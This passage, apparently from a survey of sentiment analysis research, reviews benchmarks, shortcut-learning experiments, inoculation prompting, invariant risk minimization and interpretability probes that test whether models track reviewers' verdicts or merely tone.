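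Training on MAMS avoids this problem because the sentences in MAMS come from real reviews. It raised BERT's score by 8.0 points, but by only 2.1 when BERT wasn't given the aspect. The benefit of seeing more mixed sentences is therefore probably closer to 8 points than to the 20 that BERT gained from adversarial training. Both numbers are rough because MAMS also contains about three times as many training examples as the 2014 restaurant set.

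### Newer fine-tuned models

In July 2026, Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen ran a similar test, mainly on laptop reviews, in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Their system finds the words that express an opinion of one aspect and rewrites them to reverse that opinion, for example from "lasts all day" to "drains quickly". It keeps the edited review only if an automatic check finds that sentiment has changed for that aspect and not for the others.

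| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Changed its answer for the edited aspect | Kept its answers for the other aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6% | 61.3% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| T5 | 84.1% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| DeBERTa | 87.2% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

BERT's result is close to the 65.0% it scored on reversed laptop opinions in ARTS, although these edits were more natural. DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, did about 11 points better than BERT but still missed more than a quarter of the reversals. It also changed its answer for an unedited aspect about one time in six. For example, a new complaint about the battery might lower its rating of the screen.

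Faulty edits caused some of these failures. By the researchers' automatic measure, 7.6% of the edits they kept had not reversed the sentiment toward the chosen aspect, and 8.9% had changed the sentiment toward another one. Even after allowing for this, DeBERTa fell well short of its ordinary accuracy. Adding such edits to the training data raised performance on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but the same system had produced the test pairs, so some of this gain may again come from learning patterns in that system's edits.

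### Prompted language models

ARTS results for the chat models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from the ordinary 2014 test sets. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) tested two 2024 chat models without training them on the task. On restaurants, GPT-4o scored 87.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.9%. Both scored 83.4% on laptops. Both researchers work for the software company Snowflake and were comparing these models with their own.

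These scores are higher than those of BERT without the aspect, but they don't prove that the chat models used the aspect. In Xing and colleagues' version of the restaurant test set, only 122 of 1,120 aspects differ in sentiment from every other aspect in their sentence. A classifier that ignored the aspect but judged each sentence perfectly could therefore score about 90%.

*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts on the same 2014 data and reports results by class for a GPT model and a Gemini model. With a basic prompt, the GPT model recognised 91% of negative aspects and 92% of positive ones, but only 46% of neutral ones. The Gemini model recognised 34% of the neutral ones.

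The sentiment of the rest of a sentence could easily mislead a model about a neutral aspect. In "The waiter brought us a superb steak", the waiter is neutral, but a model that followed the sentiment of the whole sentence would answer "positive". A human reader might also give that answer, and Liskowski and Jankowski point out that annotators apply the neutral label inconsistently. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the GPT model's recognition of neutral aspects to 63%, which suggests that part of the problem was not knowing the dataset's conventions.

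*A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 on a harder task, in which they had to find the aspects in retail reviews themselves before judging the sentiment toward each. On opinions about service, GPT-4 was right 95.3% of the time and LLaMA-3 93.1%. Many of the errors came from identifying the wrong aspects, and relatively few from misjudging the sentiment toward an aspect the model had found. This is the best evidence that prompted models can usually attach an opinion to the right part of the experience. An ARTS-style test would be stronger because it would show whether they can still do this when all the other opinions in the sentence are the opposite.

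A model could pass every test described so far by identifying the tone of short phrases. In "superb battery, dim screen", it can label the opinion of the screen as negative by treating "dim" as a complaint and linking it to the screen, without working out whether the buyer would still recommend the laptop.

### CEBaB: how much each aspect changes the rating

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) measured how a review's overall rating changes when one aspect changes. Paid workers edited 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Each worker received a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, making the opinion of the service positive or removing any opinion of the noise, and had to leave everything else unchanged. The originals and edits totaled 15,089 texts.

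Five workers labelled each text's treatment of food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or impossible to tell. Five workers also rated each text overall from one to five stars. At least three of the five labels matched the editor's goal in 99% of the edits, and at least three of the five workers agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts.

The researchers then formed pairs of texts that came from the same original review and differed only in the label of one aspect. For an aspect C that changes from c to c′, the average effect over N such pairs is

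effect(C, c → c′) = (1/N) Σ [stars(text with c′) − stars(text with c)].

If editing two reviews to describe the food as good instead of bad raises one rating from two stars to four and the other from three to four, the average effect is 1.5 stars. The table gives the actual effects on readers' ratings, with BERT's for comparison.

| Aspect | Readers: negative to positive | Readers: negative opinion removed | Readers: positive opinion removed | BERT: negative to positive |
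|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.37 | −1.02 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +0.91 | −0.53 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +0.91 | −0.50 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.48 | −0.47 | +0.75 |

Food matters to readers almost twice as much as service. Removing a complaint about service raises the rating by 0.91 stars, almost as much as replacing it with praise. However, each column averages over different pairs of reviews, so small differences between columns may mean little.

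The contrast was even greater when Abraham and colleagues counted ratings only as positive or negative. Changing the food from bad to good then had an average effect of 0.77, where 1 would mean that every pair changed from negative to positive. The effect was 0.25 for service and 0.08 for noise. Readers usually still think a diner liked the restaurant when the only complaint is about the noise.

### A model with the right directions and the wrong weights

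Suppose a model's predicted rating rises by 1.4 stars when either the food or the service changes from bad to good. Readers' ratings rise by 1.84 stars for food and 0.98 for service, an average of 1.41. The model gets both directions and the average effect right, but it underestimates the effect of food by 0.44 stars and overestimates the effect of service by 0.42.

The mistake becomes visible when the two aspects conflict. Suppose that one review praises the food and criticises the service, and another does the reverse, and that the effects simply add up. Readers would rate the first restaurant higher by

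1.84 − 0.98 = 0.86 stars.

The model would give both the same rating, because 1.4 − 1.4 = 0. Its scores reflect what the diner thought of each part but not which part mattered more.

A model that measured only a review's tone could easily behave this way. "The food was wonderful and the service was awful" has much the same balance of praise and criticism as "The food was awful and the service was wonderful". To rate them differently, a model must have learned something about what people want from a restaurant. CEBaB therefore comes closer to testing judgement than MAMS or ARTS.

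### BERT's weights

BERT does better than the invented model. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the readers' ratings, using 1,755 texts that each came from a different original review, so that it couldn't learn the effects by comparing edits of the same review. BERT ranked the four aspects in the same order as the readers did, and the effects of food and noise on its predictions were within 0.06 stars of their effects on the readers' ratings. The researchers concluded that BERT had captured the real effects.

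That conclusion is too generous for service and ambiance, where BERT's effects were 45% and 37% larger than the readers'. For the pair of conflicting reviews, BERT would rate the restaurant with good food only 1.90 − 1.42 = 0.48 stars higher, a little more than half the difference for readers. One would expect this from a model that has learned that food matters most but still responds too strongly to tone.

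The comparison is rough because the readers' averages include the training reviews, while BERT's probably come only from test reviews. The test set also excludes a review if any of its versions lacked a majority rating. Five training runs gave almost identical effects, so chance in training doesn't explain the difference, but the choice of reviews might.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When BERT only had to classify reviews as positive or negative, it scored 0.97 out of 1 on macro-F1, which weights the two classes equally. A model can overrate the importance of service by almost half a star and still put nearly every review on the correct side of three stars.

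Similar measurements for current chat models are hard to find, although researchers still use CEBaB. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) turned it into a reasoning task in which the answer is the most common label among the four aspects and the overall rating. This gives noise the same weight as food, so the task can't test whether a model weighs the aspects as people do. Others have trained models on a skewed version of CEBaB. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), are among those who have used CEBaB to evaluate explanations of a model's internal workings.

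### Readers' ratings and imperfect edits

People who read the reviews, rather than the diners who ate the meals, gave the star ratings in CEBaB. The edited reviews describe meals that nobody ate, so only readers could rate them. The effects therefore measure how much readers think a rude waiter matters to a diner, which may differ from how much it really does. Readers of restaurant reviews could share a mistaken impression, as the readers of film reviews in *The Rating Game* apparently did. A model that matched every effect in CEBaB would have learned to interpret reviews as other people do. This is still useful, because a reader's estimate is a fair standard for a model that has only the text.

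Some of the edits also changed more than one aspect. A random sample that Abraham and colleagues published includes two edits of the same review. The first is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the second says "loved" instead of "hated". The first was meant to make the ambiance bad, and the second to leave out any opinion of it. But the two texts have opposite verdicts, and readers gave the first one star and the second five. Pairs like this make ambiance look more important than it is.

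Short reviews cause a related problem. In another pair, a sentence that only described the place as a hotel restaurant became "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant." The rating fell from three stars to one. Readers had no other information to judge the restaurant by, so the noise counted for far more than it would have in a longer review.

Different editors could also make different changes for the same goal. In 176 pairs, both edits started from the same review and goal, and most of these pairs ended up within one star of each other. This variation should largely average out over hundreds of pairs, but it makes any single pair weak evidence about a model.

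### SOUL: checking statements about a review

Star ratings reduce a reviewer's reasons to a single number. *SOUL* (2023), short for Sentiment and Opinion Understanding of Language, tests more directly whether a model understands those reasons. The model reads a review and a statement about the reviewer's opinions, and decides whether the statement is true, false or not given in the review. In a second task, it must also write a justification for its answer.

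The rude-courier review shows why this could be a better test than predicting the rating. A model that relied on tone would correctly predict one star. But it might also accept the statement "The buyer found the kettle faulty", which is false, because the reviewer says the kettle works. The correct answer for "The buyer likes the kettle's colour" would be "not given".

The dataset has 15,028 statements about 3,638 reviews of businesses on Yelp and of films and television programmes on IMDb. The researchers told the writers to avoid simple claims, such as that the user dislikes the product, and to write about mixed opinions, the reasons for an opinion or what the customer intended to do. A second group labelled each statement without seeing the original label, and an expert settled any disagreements.

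| Who answered | Training on SOUL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99.2% |
| Flan-T5, 13 billion parameters | None | 81.7% |
| Flan-T5, small version | Full training set | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa | Full training set | 75.5% |
| ChatGPT, May 2023 | None | 72.1% |

ChatGPT was the model that trailed people by up to 27 points. Much of that gap came from statements whose correct answer was "not given", which ChatGPT often called false. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, was 29.4 for "not given" and 85.4 for "true". Confusing "the review doesn't mention this" with "the review contradicts this" is an error, but not necessarily one about sentiment. ChatGPT saw no examples, so it may also have misunderstood how the researchers wanted it to use the labels.

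When ChatGPT had to justify its answers, its accuracy rose to 78.0%. The researchers suggest that writing a justification made it consider the review more thoroughly. The smaller models improved little or got worse, and their justifications often just copied the review. In a sample of 50, human judges and GPT-4 both gave ChatGPT's justifications good ratings but found that they could have been more concise and original.

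These results are for a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models would very likely do much better, especially as many now reason at length before answering. Later scores on SOUL are hard to find, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. A new run would be most informative with separate scores for mixed opinions and reasons and for "not given" statements, because a single accuracy figure combines errors from misreading the reviewer with errors from misunderstanding the label.

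## Tests on reviews where the usual cues stop working

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by changing which reviews it sees, without editing their wording. They can create a cue by choosing training reviews in which an irrelevant feature always appears with praise, then test the model on reviews in which that feature appears with complaints. They can also test the model on products or reviewers absent from the training data, where cues specific to that data may no longer work.

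### Training reviews in which ambiance goes with praise

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, created misleading correlations in CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews. To make mentions of ambiance predict a high rating, they removed every training review that mentioned ambiance and had fewer than four stars. They did the same for food and for service, then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each skewed set.

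Their measure of bias compares the model's accuracy on reviews that mention the topic with its accuracy on reviews that don't. With two classes, it is

bias = (gain in accuracy on positive reviews when the topic appears) − (gain in accuracy on negative reviews when the topic appears).

Suppose that mentioning music raises a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 90% to 83%. The bias is the difference between these two changes, 5 − (−7) = 12 points. Zhou and colleagues used five ratings and averaged this difference over pairs of ratings.

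| Aspect tied to praise | Bias, original training data | Bias, skewed training data | Accuracy on reviews mentioning it, original | Accuracy on reviews mentioning it, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −0.7 | 14.9 | 74.1% | 58.1% |
| Service | −0.3 | 13.1 | 74.5% | 61.6% |
| Ambiance | −0.9 | 7.0 | 75.7% | 66.0% |

Some of the lost accuracy comes from having fewer training reviews, since accuracy also fell on reviews that didn't mention the aspect. But it fell less on those reviews. For ambiance, it fell 3 points, compared with almost 10 on reviews that mentioned ambiance.

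After training on some ordinary data, DistilBERT also showed a bias of 12.1 points for music in IMDb film reviews and 11.6 points for style in Amazon shoe reviews. Zhou and colleagues treat both topics as irrelevant to the verdict, which is doubtful for style. The words most associated with style in their data include "stylish", "comfort" and "frumpy", which express opinions. A one-star review that calls a shoe stylish is a disagreement case, or close to one, so a model could get it wrong by following its tone rather than by associating style with praise. The same doubt applies to *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), which lists "flashy", "average" and "empty" among the shortcut words that annotators confirmed in Amazon reviews.

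*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) used a more strongly skewed version of the data. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had one of the top two ratings, and every other review had one of the bottom three. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024, learned to predict these ratings from prompts that included each review and a list of the aspects it mentioned, which made the pattern easier to notice. The test reviews had the reverse pattern, so the more the model had relied on ambiance, the more accuracy it lost.

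In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (June 2026), Africa and Mani used the same design with seven openly available models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,019 skewed reviews and tested it on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. On average, 40.3% of the answers followed the planted pattern. A model that used only ambiance would have followed it every time, so the rest of the review still had a large influence on these models' answers. The 40.3% may include ordinary mistakes about lukewarm reviews, and it excludes training runs in which the models did not learn the pattern.

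The planted cue, ambiance, is a topic rather than a tone, so a model that ignored it and classified reviews by how pleased they sounded would do well on the reversed test. These experiments therefore measure how easily a model comes to rely on a cue unrelated to the reviewer's opinion instead of the opinion itself, which is a different failure from confusing tone with verdict.

### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

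Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop models from learning unwanted habits from flawed training data. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds to each training prompt an instruction that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour. For the restaurant reviews, one instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They kept the ratings the same and left the instruction out at test time.

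The best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost on the reversed test because of the planted shortcut. A warning given only at test time, that ratings could take any value "regardless of category", made little difference. Instructions that named food or shoe size worked much less well than those that named ambiance, so it was not enough for the training prompt to differ from the test prompt. The method also worked when the researchers tied food to praise and removed the lists of aspects from the prompts.

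It may seem odd that telling a model to use a shortcut would stop it from learning one. The explanation is that training changes a model only as far as its answers differ from the labels. If the instruction already makes the model rate ambiance reviews higher, there is less left for training to change. Wichers and colleagues express this in a rough formula. Let T be the strength of the habit, which here could be the number of extra stars the model gives a review for mentioning ambiance. Then

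change in T without the instruction = k × (T in the training labels − T of the untrained model with the instruction),

where k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose ambiance reviews have two more stars than others in the training data, and an untrained model gives them 1.5 extra stars when instructed to and none otherwise. Ordinary training would teach it to add two stars. Training with the instruction only has to teach it to add the remaining half star, so if k is 1, the model will add half a star once the instruction is removed.

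The formula also predicts that the instructions that work best will be those that already produce the behaviour strongly in the untrained model. On the restaurant reviews, the correlation between the strength of that behaviour and accuracy on the reversed test was 0.90. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, which tested traits such as brevity and playfulness rather than reviews, k was usually close to 1.

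Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Describing the pattern worked better than ordering the model to follow it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on harmful answers in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They found that calling the assistant "malicious" in the training prompt suppressed the harmful answers almost completely, while calling it "evil" had much less effect.

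A prompt can also bring the shortcut back. When the test prompt told the model that ambiance reviews had higher ratings, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the inoculation instruction. In a later variant, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to training examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or contradictory prompts. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that bring the trait back.

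Inoculation would probably be much harder to use against tone. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, aiming to teach it only empathy. Asking for playfulness in the prompt prevented the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Telling a sentiment model that pleased-sounding reviews have high ratings would raise the same problem. Most of its predictions would then already match the buyers' verdicts, so it would learn little from training about tone or the buyers' verdicts.

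### Training a model to agree with itself

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training would weaken the ambiance shortcut. This further training rewards a model for giving similar answers across repeated samples or rewordings of a question. In one version, the model answers each prompt three times and then trains, without correct labels, on the answer to which it assigned the highest average probability per token.

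Reliance on ambiance fell in 86 of 173 training runs, about half, as we would expect if the direction of change were random. A model that has learned to treat ambiance as praise may give the same mistaken high rating every time it is asked, so checking whether its answers agree can't reveal the mistake.

Some changes were much larger than the average. Training the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading addition to the prompt reduced reliance on the pattern by 13.2 percentage points on average. A related method that matches the model's internal activations increased it by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant. The reduction is also hard to interpret because models trained by the first method averaged only 25.7% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, barely better than guessing. They may have followed the pattern less because they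 had become worse at answering questions in general.

In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reliance fell in nine of ten runs, and the average drop across all ten was 25.5 points. This is the most encouraging result, but Africa and Mani call their findings at this size exploratory. The ten runs applied five methods to the same two models, each trained only once on the skewed reviews, so they aren't ten independent tests.

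Changing the data directly has had more predictable effects. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT insert a topic into reviews that lacked it, without changing their sentiment, until the topic was equally common in reviews with good and bad ratings. This lowered DistilBERT's average bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points across eight topics in ordinary shoe, film and business reviews. Hiding the ten words most associated with each topic did not remove all of the bias, so it did not come from those words alone.

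### Invariant risk minimization

Inoculation and rebalancing require the builder to know what the shortcut is. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead requires training data from several sources in which the shortcut varies in strength. It tries to make the model rely on relations that hold equally well in all of them.

In its ideal form, IRM looks for a way of representing the text, Φ, and a classifier, w, that

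minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every source e.

R_e is the average penalty on reviews from source e. This is too hard to compute, so Grunenwald and colleagues used a common approximation, in which Φ produces the prediction itself and w is only a multiplier fixed at 1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w · Φ)‖² ].

The added term measures how quickly the penalty in each source would change if someone scaled all of the model's predictions up or down. If scaling would lower the penalty, the predictions are not the best ones for that source. For example, a cue might match the label 70% of the time in one shop's reviews and 90% of the time in another's. A model trained on both would learn to predict the label from the cue with about 80% confidence, which is too high for the first shop and too low for the second. The added term grows with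 both errors, and the model can avoid them by ignoring the cue. The number λ sets how heavily these errors count.

In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues published experiments covering three tasks and the three origins of shortcuts described earlier. The table gives accuracy after the researchers reversed the shortcut, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews: helpful or not | News articles: topic | Film plots: thriller or romance |
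|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM improved accuracy in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. But it lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data where the shortcut still worked, because the model no longer used it.

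None of the nine settings involved predicting a rating. The Amazon task was to predict whether other customers had found a book review helpful, which depends on different things from whether the reviewer liked the book. The researchers' experiment with actors' names in film reviews is closer to the question here. The names matched the review's verdict every time in one training source and 85% of the time in the other.

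With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points compared with the unaltered review. IRM reduced this loss to 14.6 points with λ at 10 and to 4.9 points with λ at 100. The higher setting also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The researchers warn that the 4.9-point figure understates the loss, because opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

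They trained only a single layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so the gains may not carry over to a large model whose weights are all trained. IRM also discards only relations that vary between the training sources, a limitation that better engineering would not remove. If pleased wording predicts high ratings equally well in every source, IRM will keep tone as a reliable cue. To train a model to use more than tone, a builder would need a source in which tone and verdict disagree more often, such as a forum known for sarcasm.

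### Prompt examples that fit two rules

Researchers can also give a model two equally good cues and see which one it uses. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples. In one experiment, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could have stood for either the sentiment or the subject of the review.

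The researchers then asked both models to classify a positive restaurant review, whose label would be 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the subject rule. Both had a strong bias toward sentiment. They were also biased toward sentiment over review length, final punctuation, capitalization and the presence of words such as "food". The version trained to follow instructions kept using sentiment even when the prompt included an instruction to use punctuation, or when half of the examples fitted only the punctuation rule.

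Zhou and colleagues found that a few skewed examples also had little effect on GPT-3.5, a slightly later model. When all the restaurant reviews in a prompt that mentioned food were positive and the rest were negative, the model's bias rose only from 0.7 to 3.2 points. The same kind of skew gave a fine-tuned DistilBERT a bias of 14.9 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that eight examples are too few to create a strong shortcut. These GPT models are long out of date, but the newer models that Africa and Mani fine-tuned on skewed reviews still learned to use ambiance, so the training method may matter more than the model's age.

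Si and colleagues compared sentiment only with cues that no sensible reader would use to judge a review. A strong preference for sentiment over punctuation is reassuring about crude shortcuts, but a model that followed only tone would have shown the same preference. A prompt made of ordinary reviews and their ratings contains a more difficult ambiguity, because the labels fit both the tone and the verdict. Their method would suit that question well, with ordinary reviews as the examples and reviews like the one about the old kettle as the test cases.

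### New reviewers

Amazon-WILDS, part of the *WILDS* collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), tests how well models predict star ratings, from one to five, for reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. DistilBERT was right for 71.9% of the test reviews on average, but for only 53.8% of those by the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that nine in ten reviewers were easier to predict.

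Chance alone would produce some variation, as there were only 75 test reviews per person. If every reviewer were equally predictable, the standard deviation would be

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 5.2 points,

and the 10th percentile would be about 65%. The remaining gap of more than 11 points must come from real differences between reviewers.

Those differences may come from how people assign stars rather than from their tone. Some people give four stars to everything they love, so a model that predicts five will repeatedly be wrong about their ratings, even if it interprets their reviews correctly. A model that receives one review at a time can't learn a particular reviewer's habit, so low accuracy on that person's reviews isn't by itself evidence that the model misread them.

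According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the WILDS researchers treated reviewers as the separate sources in invariant risk minimization (IRM) and found no consistent advantage over standard training. Other studies that Grunenwald and colleagues review suggest that IRM works best when someone has chosen the sources to expose a particular shortcut. But reviewers differ in products, vocabulary and strictness at once.

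### New kinds of product

The oldest test of this type is to train a model on some product categories and test it on others, as Dave and colleagues did in 2003. Kaushik and colleagues did a similar test with BERT, training it on film reviews and testing it on Amazon product reviews. It is less clear what counts as a new category for a prompted chat model. Rajiv and colleagues tested commercial models on product reviews without giving them labelled examples, but the models' pretraining data probably covered almost every kind of product.

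One possible reason for a fall in accuracy on a new category is that the same word can carry a different tone there. "Quiet" is praise for a vacuum cleaner but often a complaint about headphones, so a model trained on vacuum cleaner reviews may misjudge even the tone of headphone reviews. That error would not come from relying too much on tone.

Rating habits can have the same effect. Suppose buyers in a new category misunderstand the scale more often, so that 7% of labels are wrong instead of 3%. Even the accuracy of rule V, which always gives the reviewer's verdict, then falls from 97% to 93%.

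Steady accuracy across categories is just as hard to interpret. If tone and verdict disagree in 6% of kettle reviews and 6% of headphone reviews, rule T, which follows tone, scores 91.4% on both. The rule transfers perfectly because people express pleasure in similar ways whatever they buy. Testing a model on a new category can detect reliance on a cue such as "camera", which predicts approval in one shop but not in another, but it can't detect reliance on a cue that works everywhere.

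Testing a model on a different category of reviews would reveal more about its reliance on tone if tone and verdict disagreed at a different rate in that category. They might in reviews of horror films, which viewers often praise in unpleasant words. If the share of disagreement cases rose from 6% to 10% and 3% of the labels were still wrong, rule T's accuracy would fall from 91.4% to 87.6%, while rule V's would stay at 97%. But the vocabulary would change too, so the researcher would still need to examine the disagreement cases separately.

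### Sentences chosen because a model finds them hard

To find difficult text for *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on several collections of reviews and ran it on sentences from Yelp. They looked especially for sentences that the model called positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. In a second round, paid workers wrote sentences intended to fool an improved model. Five people labelled the sentiment of each of the dataset's 121,634 sentences.

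The researchers designed the DynaSent test sentences so that the best models at the time would do no better than chance, so those low scores don't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary reviews. Later models do much better. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2024), James Beno tested models on a mixture of DynaSent and film-review sentences. GPT-4o-mini scored about 79 out of 100 on macro-F1 without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored about 87.

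Potts and colleagues searched Yelp in a way that should turn up many sentences whose tone conflicts with the reviewer's verdict. But the right answer in DynaSent is the sentiment readers found in the sentence, not the number of stars. If a one-star review contains "The waiter was charming", a model that answers "positive" is correct. A high score on DynaSent therefore shows that a model can recognise tone in difficult sentences. To test whether it can also infer the verdict, a researcher would have to give it the whole review and compare its answer with the stars.

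## What the model represents internally

A researcher who has a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes before it gives an answer. For each token of a review, every layer of a language model produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Some part of these activations might vary with the reviewer's opinion of the product, or only with how pleasant the prose is.

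### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The usual kind gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the probe classifies new reviews well, the activations contain information about sentiment, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a till roll records the time of every sale, so someone could work out from it when the staff take lunch, but the till doesn't operate any differently because of this.

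To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether its answer changes. The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. If d is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it gives

h′ = h − (h · d) d.

The researcher can also add a multiple of d to h, which is called steering, or replace the value of h · d with its value for a different review, which is called patching. If removing the direction makes the model misclassify reviews and removing random directions doesn't, the model was probably using that direction. Some doubt remains, because *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) cites earlier work in which interventions had only triggered backup pathways that played no part in normal processing.

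### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early result is from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which describes a network trained to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network summarized the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units, which it updated after every character.

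One unit encoded most of the network's information about sentiment. A classifier that applied a single threshold to this unit labeled 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit also affected the text the network generated, which included "Best hammock ever!" when the unit was held at a positive value and "A waste of time and money" when it was held at a negative value.

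Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of the review's "local sentiment", which is closer to tone than to a verdict. They also suspected that the network concentrated on the last few sentences of a long review.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested how much depended on this unit by training new classifiers on the same network's summary, some without the unit and some with only the unit.

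| What the classifier received | Film sentences | Amazon products | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.8% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The classifiers did almost as well without the unit. The unit alone reached 88%, which is high for a single number but lower than the whole network's score. On film sentences, 100 units picked at random usually did better than this one. Sentiment information was evidently spread through the network. This doesn't overturn the finding about the text the network generates, since a newly trained classifier can use information that the network doesn't use.

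Donnelly and Roegiest also added one word to the end of every test review. Adding "Terrible" cut accuracy on Amazon products from 91.4% to 48.0%, and adding "Wonderful" cut it to 77.1%. When they averaged the network's state over the whole review instead of using only its final state, accuracy stayed at about 90%. The test is a little unfair, since a person might also hesitate over a short, happy review that ended in "Terrible". Still, the original classifier's predictions depended heavily on the end of the review.

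### A sentiment direction in language models

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024, first released in 2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction instead of a single unit. They mainly used GPT-2 and Pythia, openly available models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and did not fine-tune them.

Researchers recorded a language model's activations at the adjective in template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They then used three methods to find a direction in those activations that represents sentiment. The first sorted the activations into two clusters without using labels and took the line between the centres. The second trained a probe. The third searched for the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative sentence did most to reverse the model's next word.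 All three gave nearly the same direction.

The direction reflects context as well as individual words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the activations at "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side and move to the positive side after a few layers. The same reversal occurred in nearly all of 27 similar examples.

To test whether the models used the direction, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia classify film-review sentences and kept only those it got right, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then replaced parts of the activations with their averages over the dataset.

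| What they replaced | Where | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Every token | Above 99% |
| Sentiment direction | Every token | 62% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | 82% |
| All activations | Commas only | 81% |

On full IMDb reviews, removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%. Pythia clearly relied on it.

More surprisingly, the commas accounted for 18 of the 38 points lost, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model apparently stores a summary of each clause at the punctuation mark that follows and uses it later. These summaries matter more over longer distances. In short invented stories, changing the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing it at the opinion phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, the ratio was 1.15.

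A model that summarises each clause has some of what it needs to classify the lovely-box review, where two positive clauses come before the one that matters. It would still have to give the last clause more weight than the others, and the comma experiments didn't test whether it does.

### Pleasant wording or an attitude to something

Some evidence suggests that the direction tracks pleasantness in general. In GPT-2's first layer, it responded to words that express no opinion, including medical terms such as "migraine" and the names of politicians. The removal experiments can't show whether this is true, because removing a direction that tracked only tone would have hurt performance on ordinary film reviews just as much.

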